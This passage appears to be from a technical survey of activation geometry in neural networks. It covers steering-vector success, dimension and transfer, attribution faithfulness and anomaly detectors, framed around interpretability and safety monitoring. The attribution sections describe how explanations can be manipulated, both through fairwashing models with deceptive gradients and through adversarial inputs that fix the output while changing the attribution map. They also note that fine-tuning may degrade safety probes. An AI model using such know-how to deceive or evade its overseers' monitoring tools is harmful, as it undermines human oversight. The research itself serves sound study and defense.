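The signal-to-noise ratio may predict steerability partly because both depend on the length of the steering vector. Steerability is a slope, the change per unit of λ, and a longer vector pushes activations farther at the same λ. The ratio's numerator is the squared length of that vector. But length cannot be the whole explanation. On the persona datasets, the numerator alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models but at only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models, where the full ratio reached 0.70 and 0.65.

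### An artificial test of why separation works

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that separation predicts steerability because it shows how closely μ matches the true direction of the behavior. No one knows the true direction in a real model, so they tested the idea on artificial activations. Each was a sum of one target feature and 20 to 120 background features, which were equally common in both classes. The target feature was stronger on average in the positive class. They varied the size of this difference, the number of active background features and how much the features' directions overlapped across 6,000 runs.

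The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between μ and the target direction, −0.33 with the number of active features, and −0.01 with their overlap. Intrinsic dimension had a correlation of −0.42 with the same cosine across all runs, but the median correlation was about zero within groups of runs that differed only in the gap and the random seed.

A short calculation suggests that the high correlation is almost built into the experiment. Let Δ be the gap between the true class means, T the total variance of the two classes added together, and n the number of pairs. If the background features vary independently in the two classes, averaging over n pairs leaves a random error in μ with a squared length of about T/n. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

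SNR ≈ (Δ² + T/n) / T,

and the cosine π between μ and the target direction satisfies

π² ≈ Δ² / (Δ² + T/n) = 1 − 1/(n · SNR).

With the 400 pairs used here, a ratio of 0.005 implies a cosine of about 0.71, and a ratio of 0.025 implies 0.95. The cosine must rise with the ratio because only sampling error can move μ away from the target.

Sampling error seems to matter much less in real models. Braun found that for most datasets, a steering vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Yet steerability varied widely among vectors built from 250 pairs. This variation more likely arises because different questions in the same dataset need different directions, so even a precisely measured average direction works poorly for many of them.

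### Do the differences point the same way?

Braun's results support this explanation. In the six most steerable datasets, only 9.5% to 22.5% of test prompts moved the wrong way, depending on the format of the training prompts. In the six least steerable datasets, about half of the test prompts moved the wrong way, which is no better than a random push.

The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. The steering vector is shorter because it averages differences that point in different directions, which cancels much of their length. If all the differences in a dataset are equally long, their mean alignment is exactly 1 divided by this length ratio, which gives about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

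Braun also measured class separation along the steering direction, using the same signal-to-noise ratio as in the analysis of probe transfer. Across the 36 datasets, both this separation and mean alignment correlated significantly with the average effect of steering and with the share of prompts that moved the wrong way. The correlations with that share are useful because a longer steering vector does not by itself make more prompts move in the right direction.

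In the least steerable datasets, the two classes overlapped along the steering direction, but a trained classifier found other directions that separated them completely. This separation may be overfitting, because the classifier had only 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each. It therefore doesn't establish that the model represents these behaviors clearly along a different direction.

Braun built steering vectors from seven training prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format was consistently best, and the same datasets tended to be hard to steer with every format.

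However, Braun steered at only one layer, so a behavior that seems unsteerable there may be steerable at another. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched for the best layer and strength for each of 20 concepts in three models, using a language model to judge the resulting text. Searching only the 15 layers where the differences were most aligned at the end of the prompt cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by about 40%. This restriction noticeably reduced performance in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept.

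They also measured how much the direction changes from question to question. Their measure, *granularity*, is the average cosine between differences from the same question divided by the average over all pairs. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.3, granularity is 2, and the direction is fairly consistent within a question but not across questions. Granularity correlated at −0.46 with the best score found for a concept. This correlation is weaker than Bhattarai and Alhanai's, but the test was harder because the search could compensate for a poor choice of layer or a short vector.

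### Higher dimension and transfer to new classes

Dimension was a better predictor than class separation for image classifiers. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the geometry of the classes a network was trained on predicts how well its activations can distinguish classes that were not in its training data.

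The activations of each class form a cloud, and the cloud's *effective dimension* depends on the classification task. For each of many random draws, a formula picks the point in each cloud that matters most for separating the classes, called the *anchor point*. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud's anchor points spread around their center. Parts of a cloud that rarely affect the separation count for little, whereas ordinary measures of dimension weight every activation equally.

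Effective dimension is one part of a formula for N, the number of dimensions in the definition of manifold capacity:

N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)).

P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension, and R is the spread of the anchor points relative to the distance of their center from the origin. Ψ, called *utility*, lies between 0 and 1. It falls when clouds shrink without becoming easier to separate. With P = 2, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 11. Halving D halves N, so a lower dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate.

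Chou and colleagues trained networks of several designs on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, varying the optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and random seed. All the networks reached above 99% training accuracy and 88% to 95% test accuracy. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its activations for the 100 different classes of CIFAR-100.

Accuracy on the new classes varied widely, and accuracy on the old ones predicted it only weakly and inconsistently. Networks with lower effective dimension and utility transferred worse. This held across network designs and optimizers, and when the new classes came from ImageNet. The participation ratio of each class was also a strong predictor, so the more complicated measure may not be necessary.

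A second test used 20 published network designs, each with two sets of weights trained on ImageNet. The version 2 weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues predicted that the version with both higher effective dimension and higher utility would transfer better, and made no prediction if the differences were within the estimation error. They then compared the two versions on nine new datasets, including flowers, cars and skin lesions.

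The rule gave a prediction for 14 designs and was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. But the rule picked version 1 for 13 of the 14 designs, and always choosing version 1 would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67%. The rule's entire advantage over always choosing version 1 comes from WideResNet-50, for which it correctly picked version 2 on eight of the nine datasets. The controlled training runs are therefore better evidence that dimension matters.

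However, when Chou and colleagues kept the original classes but added noise, fog or other distortions to the pictures, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, and dimension did not show the same pattern. Untrained networks also have a high dimension and transfer poorly. A high dimension is therefore a good sign only among networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

These results seem to contradict earlier findings, but those concern classes the network was trained to recognize. In 2019, Alessio Ansuini and colleagues found that image classifiers with a lower intrinsic dimension in their last layers tended to be more accurate. Researchers have also described *neural collapse*, in which the activations of each class shrink toward a single point late in training. A network trained only to tell cats from trucks can discard information about fur length and the number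 of wheels without losing accuracy. This simplifies its activations, but a new classifier for cat breeds would need the discarded information.

### Falling dimension during training

*Less is More* tracks the local dimension of a language model's activations during training, without using labels. The method samples up to 60,000 token activations from many texts, finds the 128 nearest neighbors of each, estimates each neighborhood's dimension with TwoNN and averages the estimates.

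Fine-tuning lowered this average mainly on text like the training data. After RoBERTa trained on a set of dialogues, the average fell by 1.19 standard deviations on held-out dialogues from the same set, but changed by only 0.08 on Reddit comments and 0.10 on Wikipedia.

Three further experiments compared dimension with performance. In the first, small transformers were trained on addition modulo 197, in which 155 + 88 = 46. All of them soon fitted their training examples, but some solved new sums only much later, a delay known as *grokking*. Local dimension on the training data fell sharply in these models but stayed mostly flat in models that had seen only 10% or 15% of all possible sums and did not learn the rule within 60,000 steps. The fall began at about the same time as accuracy on new sums started to rise, so it gave little advance warning. It was still informative, because the two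 groups could not be told apart by their accuracy on the training data.

The second experiment trained a model to track what a user wants during a conversation. Held-out loss reached its minimum after 7,500 batches, which would normally be a reason to stop training. But local dimension kept falling and accuracy kept rising until both leveled off at about 25,000 batches.

In the third, a model learned to recognize emotions in dialogue. Its average local dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then rose to about 8. Loss on held-out data also rose after the first epoch, a sign of overfitting. However, the model kept improving on rare emotions until about the third epoch while getting worse on common ones, so the rise in dimension did not mean performance was falling on every emotion.

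From these results, *Less is More* proposes the rule of thumb that performance tends to improve when average local dimension falls. The rule applies only to changes within one model, because local dimension also depends on the model's architecture and the sampling settings. Even within one model, the rule has exceptions. For example, when Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, accuracy and average LID rose together. They measured LID at the last token of each answer instead of across all tokens, which may explain the difference.

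### Why the useful sign changes

Dimension reflects variation in activations whether or not that variation is useful. Some of it is irrelevant to the current task, and some would be useful for other tasks. Training on one task can remove both kinds. When it does, performance on that task improves as dimension falls, as in most of the experiments in *Less is More*, but performance on new classes may get worse, as in the experiments by Chou and colleagues. During overfitting, dimension can rise again because the model starts to store details of individual training examples, which help with neither the current task nor new classes.

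Steering success depends on whether the differences between paired answers share one direction and on how large the remaining variation is. Dimension measures neither, so there is little reason to expect its correlation with steering success to have a consistent sign.

A safety probe could be affected in the same way as Chou and colleagues' new classifiers. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for customer service and monitors it with a probe for cyberattack requests. Local dimension might fall and customer service improve while the model discards information the probe needs. None of these studies tested this, but the company could check by retraining the probe on the fine-tuned model and measuring its AUROC on held-out attack requests.

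## Judging where attributions can be trusted

Researchers can check a probe's prediction against a label, but an attribution rarely has a known right answer, so they usually test its *faithfulness*, meaning how well its scores match the effect of changing a feature or component of the model. Geometry can identify some unfaithful attributions. The curvature of the model's output has so far been the most useful geometric property for this, rather than the shape of the data around the input.

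### From gradients to attribution patching

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself. Multiplying each feature's gradient by the feature's value gives *input × gradient*, which is exact when the output is a weighted sum. *Integrated gradients* instead averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the input x. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line),

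and the scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄).

The difference between input × gradient and integrated gradients matters when the output levels off. Take f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) at x = 3, where the output is 0.95. The gradient there is only 0.05, so input × gradient attributes 0.15 to x, although setting x to zero would lower the output by 0.95. Integrated gradients uses the average gradient between 0 and 3, which is 0.317, and attributes 3 · 0.317 = 0.95 to x.

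*Activation patching* measures the effect of an internal component. A researcher runs the model on two similar inputs, replaces the component's activation a in one run with its activation a + δ from the other, and records the change in an output score M, such as the log-probability of the correct next word. Each component needs its own run. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all components from one backward pass:

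estimated effect = (gradient of M at a) · δ.

On the curve above, a patch from 3 to 0 has an estimated effect of −0.15 and a true effect of −0.95, so the estimate is too small in magnitude. A patch from 0 to 3 has an estimated effect of 3 and a true effect of 0.95, so the estimate is too large.

Both errors occur in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports estimates about twice as large as the measured effects, with an R² of only 0.27 between the two. *AtP* (2024) found many effects that attribution patching missed, especially in the keys and queries of attention modules. If a token receives an attention weight of 0.001, the gradient of that weight with respect to the token's attention score is also about 0.001. When a patch raises the score by 10, the linear estimate of the change in weight is therefore 0.01, but the weight actually rises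 to 0.96. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 here. To reduce this error, *AtP* recomputes attention exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the network.

### Predicting the error from curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, developed a warning signal for individual estimates. Let H be the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. The error of attribution patching is then

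true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

and the reliability score compares the computable part with the estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|.

Computing δᵀHδ takes one extra backward pass. For the patch from 3 to 0 on the curve above, R is 1.5, so the error may be larger than the estimate.

Across 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the estimates' relative error, measured against activation patching, and an AUROC of 0.70 for detecting errors above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with large errors, but only 36% of the flagged components had large errors. It follows that about 16% of all estimates had large errors, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. A low score is therefore good evidence that an estimate is sound, but a high score is mainly a reason to check it.

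Adding the term ½ δᵀHδ can also correct the estimate. The table gives the mean error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to identify which of two people a sentence refers to. The last column gives the error when the patch is split into five smaller steps and each step is corrected.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
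|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

A single correction made the estimates for Pythia-410M worse because the patches were too large for one correction. On the simple curve, a single correction for the patch from 0 to 3 likewise changes the estimate from 3 to −1.5, which has the wrong sign, while five steps give 0.88. The estimates on the factual tasks hardly improved, so curvature at the starting point does not explain every failure.

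The curvature has to be measured across the whole network. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between this curvature and that of a neuron's own activation function, and corrections based on the activation function alone made the estimates much worse. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proves a related result for scores on input tokens. Where the output is curved, the error of a gradient-only estimate grows with the square of the change in the input.

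### Curvature of the output and shape of the data

Unlike local intrinsic dimension (LID) and density, the output's curvature does not depend on where the data lie. The curve above bends the same way at x = 3 whether there are a thousand training examples nearby or none.

An attribution can also mislead when the model has no curvature. Suppose two pixels have the same brightness in every image in the data. One model outputs their average, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and another outputs 50.5x₁ − 49.5x₂. The models agree on every image. When both pixels equal 1, input × gradient gives them scores of 0.5 and 0.5 in the first model, but 50.5 and −49.5 in the second. The second pair correctly describes how the second model's output would change if one pixel changed alone, but the two pixels never differ in this data.

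*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) describes how a developer could manipulate gradient attributions to deceive. If the data lie on a surface within the input space, a model's outputs on that surface don't determine its derivatives perpendicular to the surface. A developer could therefore train a model that behaves normally on real data but has whatever gradient attributions they want.

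### Changing an explanation without changing the output

An attacker can also manipulate explanations by altering the input. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took pairs of photographs and altered one, such as a dog, until its attribution map matched that of the other, such as a cat. They searched for an altered image x′ that minimized

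‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the attribution map, g is the network's output and γ sets the importance of keeping the output fixed. They tried this on 100 images for each of six attribution methods. The alterations were barely visible, the predicted class never changed, and the output typically changed by about 0.001. The maps nevertheless closely resembled their targets.

Their explanation starts from the surface formed by inputs that share the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so moving along it turns the gradient wherever the surface bends, even though the output stays the same. For f = x² + y², the surfaces are circles and the gradient points straight outward. Moving 0.1 along a circle turns the gradient by 0.6 degrees if the radius is 10, but by 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1.

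If h is the gradient scaled to length 1, the change between two points p and q on the surface satisfies

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q).

Here λ_max is the strongest curvature nearby (for a circle, 1 divided by the radius), d is the shortest distance along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. On the small circle the bound is 10 · 0.1 = 1, close to the actual change of 0.96.

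The factor β measures how sharply the network's activation function bends. Many image classifiers use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, creating a kink there. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced it with the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which rounds off the kink. Computing attributions with β near 1 largely restored the original maps and made new attacks harder. However, the resulting map explains a smoothed version of the network rather than the network itself.

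The bound guarantees stable attributions where curvature is low, but high curvature does not prove that an attribution is wrong. Curvature is also awkward to measure in ReLU networks, because their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks. A simple check could therefore give a curvature of zero even if the network's gradient changes abruptly a short distance away.

An attribution method can be stable without being faithful, since one that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) measured both properties for two popular methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and LIME fits a simple model to the outputs around an input. The study found no pattern linking the stability of their explanations to their faithfulness.

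### Gradients along the data

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, proposed that an attribution is meaningful only if it points along the data. At each image, the *tangent space* contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and still look natural. They measured the share of an attribution E that lies in this space:

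share = ‖projection of E onto the tangent space‖ / ‖E‖.

The expected share of a random vector's length that lies in the tangent space is about √(k/d), where k is the dimension of the data and d is the number of pixels. Researchers trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and used it to generate new digits that varied in only 10 directions among 1,024 pixels, so that they knew the tangent space exactly. A random vector's expected share was therefore about 0.1. The average share was 0.31 for the gradients of an ordinary classifier and 0.40 for input × gradient. Input × gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) had higher shares than the plain gradient on all six datasets.

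The evaluation included human judgments. When asked which attribution better highlighted the object in a small photograph, participants chose input × gradient in 217 of 300 comparisons and the plain gradient in 36. The average share was 0.43 for input × gradient and 0.27 for the plain gradient. Participants also compared random pairs of attributions for the same digit. In 600 comparisons, they found the attribution with the higher share more structured 315 times and the one with the lower share more structured 143 times.

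These votes measure how sensible an attribution looks, which can differ from how well it describes the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, though it has no connection with the classifier, so they treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient. A second test removed the pixels with the highest scores, retrained the classifier and measured the loss of accuracy. Input × gradient did best among the attribution methods on the digits, but ranking pixels by the tangent space alone did even better. That ranking uses no information about the classifier, so good results on this test can come from knowledge of the data as well as knowledge of the model.

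A classifier can be accurate without having gradients aligned with the data. Alignment rose early in training and then fell as the classifier fitted its labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also prove that a classifier with no errors can have gradients perpendicular to the data on almost half of its inputs. Training on adversarial images raised the average share of the gradient lying along the data from 0.31 to 0.68 on the digits. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) explains why. If a model responds less to changes that leave the data than to changes along it, its gradient must lie mostly along the data. Srinivas and Bordt also found that excessive robustness reduces accuracy.

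### Perturbations that leave the data

Most faithfulness tests change the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes three common measures. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the prediction after removing the top-scoring features. If deleting three words lowers a probability from 0.9 to 0.3, comprehensiveness is 0.6. *Sufficiency* is the drop after keeping only the top features. *Completeness* checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Integrated gradients passes this test automatically. The scores of 50.5 and −49.5 in the two-pixel example also pass, so passing is weak evidence of faithfulness.

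Removing features can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the model's response to such inputs depends partly on its random initial weights, which have nothing to do with the explanation a user wants. They compared five ways of removing features and found that some produced more unusual inputs than others. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) rejects any attribution built on artificial inputs from outside the data. That is too strict for safety work, which often has to determine how a model reacts to unusual inputs.

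Activation patching has the same problem, even though researchers use it as the ground truth for judging attribution patching. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods often push activations outside the model's natural distribution. It cites experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. However, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that "out of distribution" often makes little sense for internal components. The components' activations nearly determine one another, so changing one alone almost always creates a combination that no input would produce.

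Some tools already flag such patches. *reward-lens* (2026) computes the Mahalanobis distance of each patched activation from ordinary activations and by default flags distances above 2. This threshold looks far too low for activations with many coordinates. If activations follow a normal distribution, their typical distance is the square root of the number of coordinates, or 64 for 4,096 coordinates, so the tool would flag nearly everything. It also labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs. This rule needs an independent check because a large effect could be genuine.

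### Where sparse autoencoders fail

Many recent attributions score learned features instead of words or neurons. The features usually come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where b is a fixed vector and most of the strengths a₁ to aₙ are zero. The *reconstruction error* is the part of h that the sum leaves out, and attributions to the features say nothing about that part.

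The size of an SAE's reconstruction error on a token can largely be predicted from the model's activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used linear regression to predict the squared error from the activations of three Gemma and Llama models. The predictions explained 70% to 95% of the variance between tokens, though they were worse in the first and last few layers. Some of this predictability may come from the length of the activation, because an activation twice as long has four times the squared error if the relative error is the same. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

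Comparing h with its reconstruction gives the error directly, so it can be used as a warning without being predicted. But a small error does not show that the features are right. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one direction. If that direction is (1, 0), an SAE can use the features (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), which add up to it. The reconstruction is perfect, but neither feature matches the direction the model uses, and removing one leaves an activation that never occurs.

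Tests of attributions to SAE features also need to control for which features are active. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores computed for each sentence with scores averaged over many sentences, and checked both by removing features in 100 sentences. The sentence-level scores ranked features by importance much better, but only because they distinguished inactive features from active ones. Among active features, they ranked importance no better, though they still predicted the direction of each effect better.

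### Curved features

Some concepts may not fit a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that in Llama-3.1-8B the days of the week form a loop, and temperatures and ages also form smooth structures. An SAE can represent a loop by covering it with many features, each active on a short arc. If only one feature can be active at a time, 4 evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to 71% of the loop's radius, 8 leave 38% and 24 leave 13%. Adding features for the same loop therefore keeps reducing the error, but *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that this may leave less capacity for rarer features.

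Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs often mix such local features with broader ones, which makes the underlying shape hard to recognize from any single feature. An attribution could then split the effect of "day of the week" among a dozen features, each with a small score, and a reader might conclude that the day hardly matters.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape of the activations predicts SAE reconstruction error. They used 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. In each layer, the error falls roughly as n^(−α), where n is the number of SAE features. If α is 0.18, doubling n lowers the error by about 12%. They compared each layer's α with the intrinsic dimension and curvature of its activations. Curvature here means how sharply the surface containing the activations bends.

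In the larger model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation in α between layers, and dimension alone explained 81%. Both change systematically with depth, so the researchers also predicted α for blocks of neighboring layers left out of the fit. Predictions from dimension and curvature together had an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other, better than any formula based on depth alone.

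Dimension and curvature are strongly correlated in real models, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where the two varied independently. On surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as features were added, and curvature explained only 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the error that remained with the largest dictionary, at 51% compared with 23% for dimension. This is probably because a sum of a few fixed directions is flat, so it fits a curved surface less well farther from the point where they touch. For example, a straight line touching a circle of radius 1 is about 0.02 away from the circle at a distance of 0.2 from the point of contact, and about 0.08 away at a distance of 0.4.

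This is good evidence that curved, high-dimensional activations are harder for SAEs to reconstruct, but it concerns whole layers. It doesn't show whether the tokens with the largest errors within a layer lie in its most curved or highest-dimensional neighborhoods. Researchers could test this by comparing each token's relative error with the LID and curvature around it.

### The missing test of LID and density

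No published study appears to have tested whether LID or neighborhood density predicts how faithful attributions are on single inputs. In 2019, Yunzhe Jia, James Bailey and colleagues used LID to improve local explanations by generating more realistic artificial neighbors, but they did not use it to decide which explanations to trust. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses density to check whether altered inputs still resemble the data.

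Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*. On ten tabular datasets, they measured how much SHAP scores changed under small changes to the input. They also used each input's nearest neighbors to compute two kinds of uncertainty, one high where the neighbors' labels disagree and the other high where neighbors are sparse. Explanations tended to be less stable where labels disagreed, with rank correlations from −0.31 to 0.68. Discarding the 30% of inputs with the sparsest neighbors strengthened this relationship on eight datasets and left it unchanged on two.

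Density alone could be misleading, because explanations can be unstable in a dense region where classes mix. The study also measured stability, and its evidence for rejecting explanations in sparse regions is mostly individual examples.

A direct test could use attribution patching, because activation patching provides a measured effect for every estimate:

1. Choose one task, such as the name task, and write about 1,000 varied pairs of prompts.
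2. For each pair, compute the estimated and measured effects of every attention head, and record the error on the five most important heads.
3. Measure LID and the distance to the k-th neighbor for the activations before and after patching, using a separate reference set.
4. Record simpler predictors: the reliability score R, the size of the patch, the length of the prompt and the model's confidence.
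5. Fit a formula for the error on half of the pairs, with and without LID and density, and compare the two versions on the other half.

Using a single task keeps differences between tasks from being mistaken for effects of local geometry. The number of prompts matters because the effect may be small. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 780 pairs. With 50 pairs, as in several of Zhang and Wang's tasks, a study would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.4 or more. LID and density are worth computing only if they improve on R, since R already measures the curvature that causes much of the error.

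## Choosing and judging an anomaly detector

Every anomaly detector depends on an assumption about how normal activations are arranged, and it makes mistakes where that assumption is wrong. Four common detectors differ mainly in whether they allow density and dimension to vary from place to place.

### What each detector assumes

Mahalanobis distance from the mean assumes that normal activations form one ellipsoid, densest in the middle. If they form two clusters, the detector scores the empty space between them as the most normal. A common variant uses one mean per class but a single covariance matrix for all classes, which assumes that every class has the same shape.

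Using the distance r to the k-th nearest neighbor as an anomaly score requires no assumption about how normal activations are distributed overall. But a single alarm threshold on r is appropriate only if normal activations are about equally far apart everywhere.

The local outlier factor (LOF) avoids this by comparing a point's density with that of its neighbors. A simplified version, SLOF, averages a ratio of k-th-neighbor distances over the k nearest neighbors o of a point x:

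SLOF(x) = average of r(x) / r(o).

*Dimensionality-aware outlier detection* (DAO), the method that Anderberg and colleagues proposed, raises each ratio to the power of the neighbor's local intrinsic dimension (LID):

DAO(x) = average of (r(x) / r(o))^LID(o).

The exponent turns a ratio of distances into a ratio of densities. A ball of radius r(o) around o holds k reference points. Because the count grows as the radius to the power LID(o), a ball of radius r(x) around o should hold (r(x)/r(o))^LID(o) times as many. A ball of the same radius around x holds k. DAO therefore estimates how many times as much data there is around the neighbors as around x. SLOF is the special case in which every LID is 1.

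A detector that ignores local dimension can rank points in the wrong order. Suppose normal activations lie in two regions, one two-dimensional and the other 20-dimensional. Ordinary points are at distance 1 from their k-th nearest neighbor in the two-dimensional region and at distance 4 in the 20-dimensional region. Point A lies at the edge of the two-dimensional region, B at the edge of the 20-dimensional region, and C is an ordinary point in the 20-dimensional region.

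| Point | r | Neighbors' r | Neighbors' LID | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 20 | 1.5 | 3,325 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking by r makes the ordinary point C look more anomalous than A. SLOF corrects this but ranks A above B, even though data are only 4 times sparser around A than around its neighbors, and more than 3,000 times sparser around B than around its neighbors. DAO ranks all three correctly, with B first, then A, then C.

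The exponent also magnifies errors in the LID estimate. The Levina–Bickel estimator gave about 15 for a 20-dimensional sphere, and an LID of 15 would lower B's score from 3,325 to 438. B would still rank first, but the ranking could change when scores are closer.

### Does adjusting for dimension help?

Anderberg and colleagues compared DAO with SLOF, LOF and the k-th-neighbor distance on 480 artificial and 393 real datasets. Each artificial dataset had two clusters of 800 points, one with 8 dimensions and the other with between 2 and 32. They labeled about 5% of each cluster as outliers, choosing the points farthest from its center in Mahalanobis distance.

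All four methods did equally well when both clusters had 8 dimensions. As the gap between their dimensions grew, DAO kept its accuracy and the others got worse. The k-th-neighbor distance lost almost 0.01 AUROC relative to DAO for each extra dimension of difference, or roughly 0.2 when the clusters had 8 and 32 dimensions.

On the real datasets, DAO had the best average rank, and its lead was significant at a level of 10⁻¹⁶. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because 350 of the datasets come from a single collection and many may be variants of the same source data. The comparison may also favor DAO. For every method, the researchers used the number of neighbors that gave the highest AUROC. For DAO, they also tried 12 values of a second setting, the number of neighbors used to estimate LID. If they chose the best of these in the same way, DAO had more chances to do well.

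If LID is useful for forecasting, DAO's advantage should be larger in datasets where LID varies more. The researchers measured this spread as the average absolute difference between the natural logarithms of two points' LIDs. A spread of 0.69 means that two points' LIDs typically differ by a factor of two.

| DAO compared with | Artificial data: correlation of gain with difference in dimension | Real data: correlation of gain with LID spread | Real data: AUROC gain per unit of spread |
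|---|---|---|---|
| k-th-neighbor distance | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.059 |
| SLOF | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| LOF | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.046 |

DAO's advantage grows with the spread, but the effect is small on real data. Raising the spread from 0 to 0.69 adds 0.03 to 0.04 to the expected advantage, and the spread explains 2% to 12% of the variation in the advantage. The advantage was also slightly larger where neighboring points had dissimilar LIDs.

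Estimation noise probably weakens the relationship. With 20 neighbors per estimate, sampling error alone would produce a spread of about 0.26 even if the true dimension were the same everywhere. The artificial data also suited DAO unusually well, because the labels marked the points with the lowest density within each cluster, which is close to what DAO estimates. The spread of LID therefore helps only a little in choosing between these detectors. Its main advantage is that it can be computed without labels.

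DAO's performance also depended on the LID estimator. It did best with the Levina–Bickel estimator and TLE. Anderberg and colleagues prefer Levina–Bickel because TLE averages over the neighborhood and could give an outlier the dimension of the normal points around it. With LIDL, which estimates dimension from a fitted density model, DAO sometimes did worse than LOF.

### When one ellipsoid is enough

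Mahalanobis distance often works well despite its strong assumption, but how well depends heavily on the network. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 58.2% for one image classifier and 31.3% for a similar one, and attributes much of the problem to activation vectors that vary widely in length. Scaling every vector to length 1 reduces the problem.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared detectors on 12 ImageNet-trained image classifiers, using five sets of unfamiliar pictures. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the average false-positive rate was 40.1% for a nearest-neighbor detector, 37.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 36.0% for Mahalanobis distance with normalized vectors. The choice of network mattered much more, with the rate for plain Mahalanobis distance ranging from 25.3% to 45.7% across the 12 classifiers.

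They then looked for a property of the familiar data that would predict these differences. The best candidate was the average LID multiplied by how steeply within-class variance falls from one principal component to the next. Detection tended to be better when this product was low, and neither factor was enough by itself to predict the differences.

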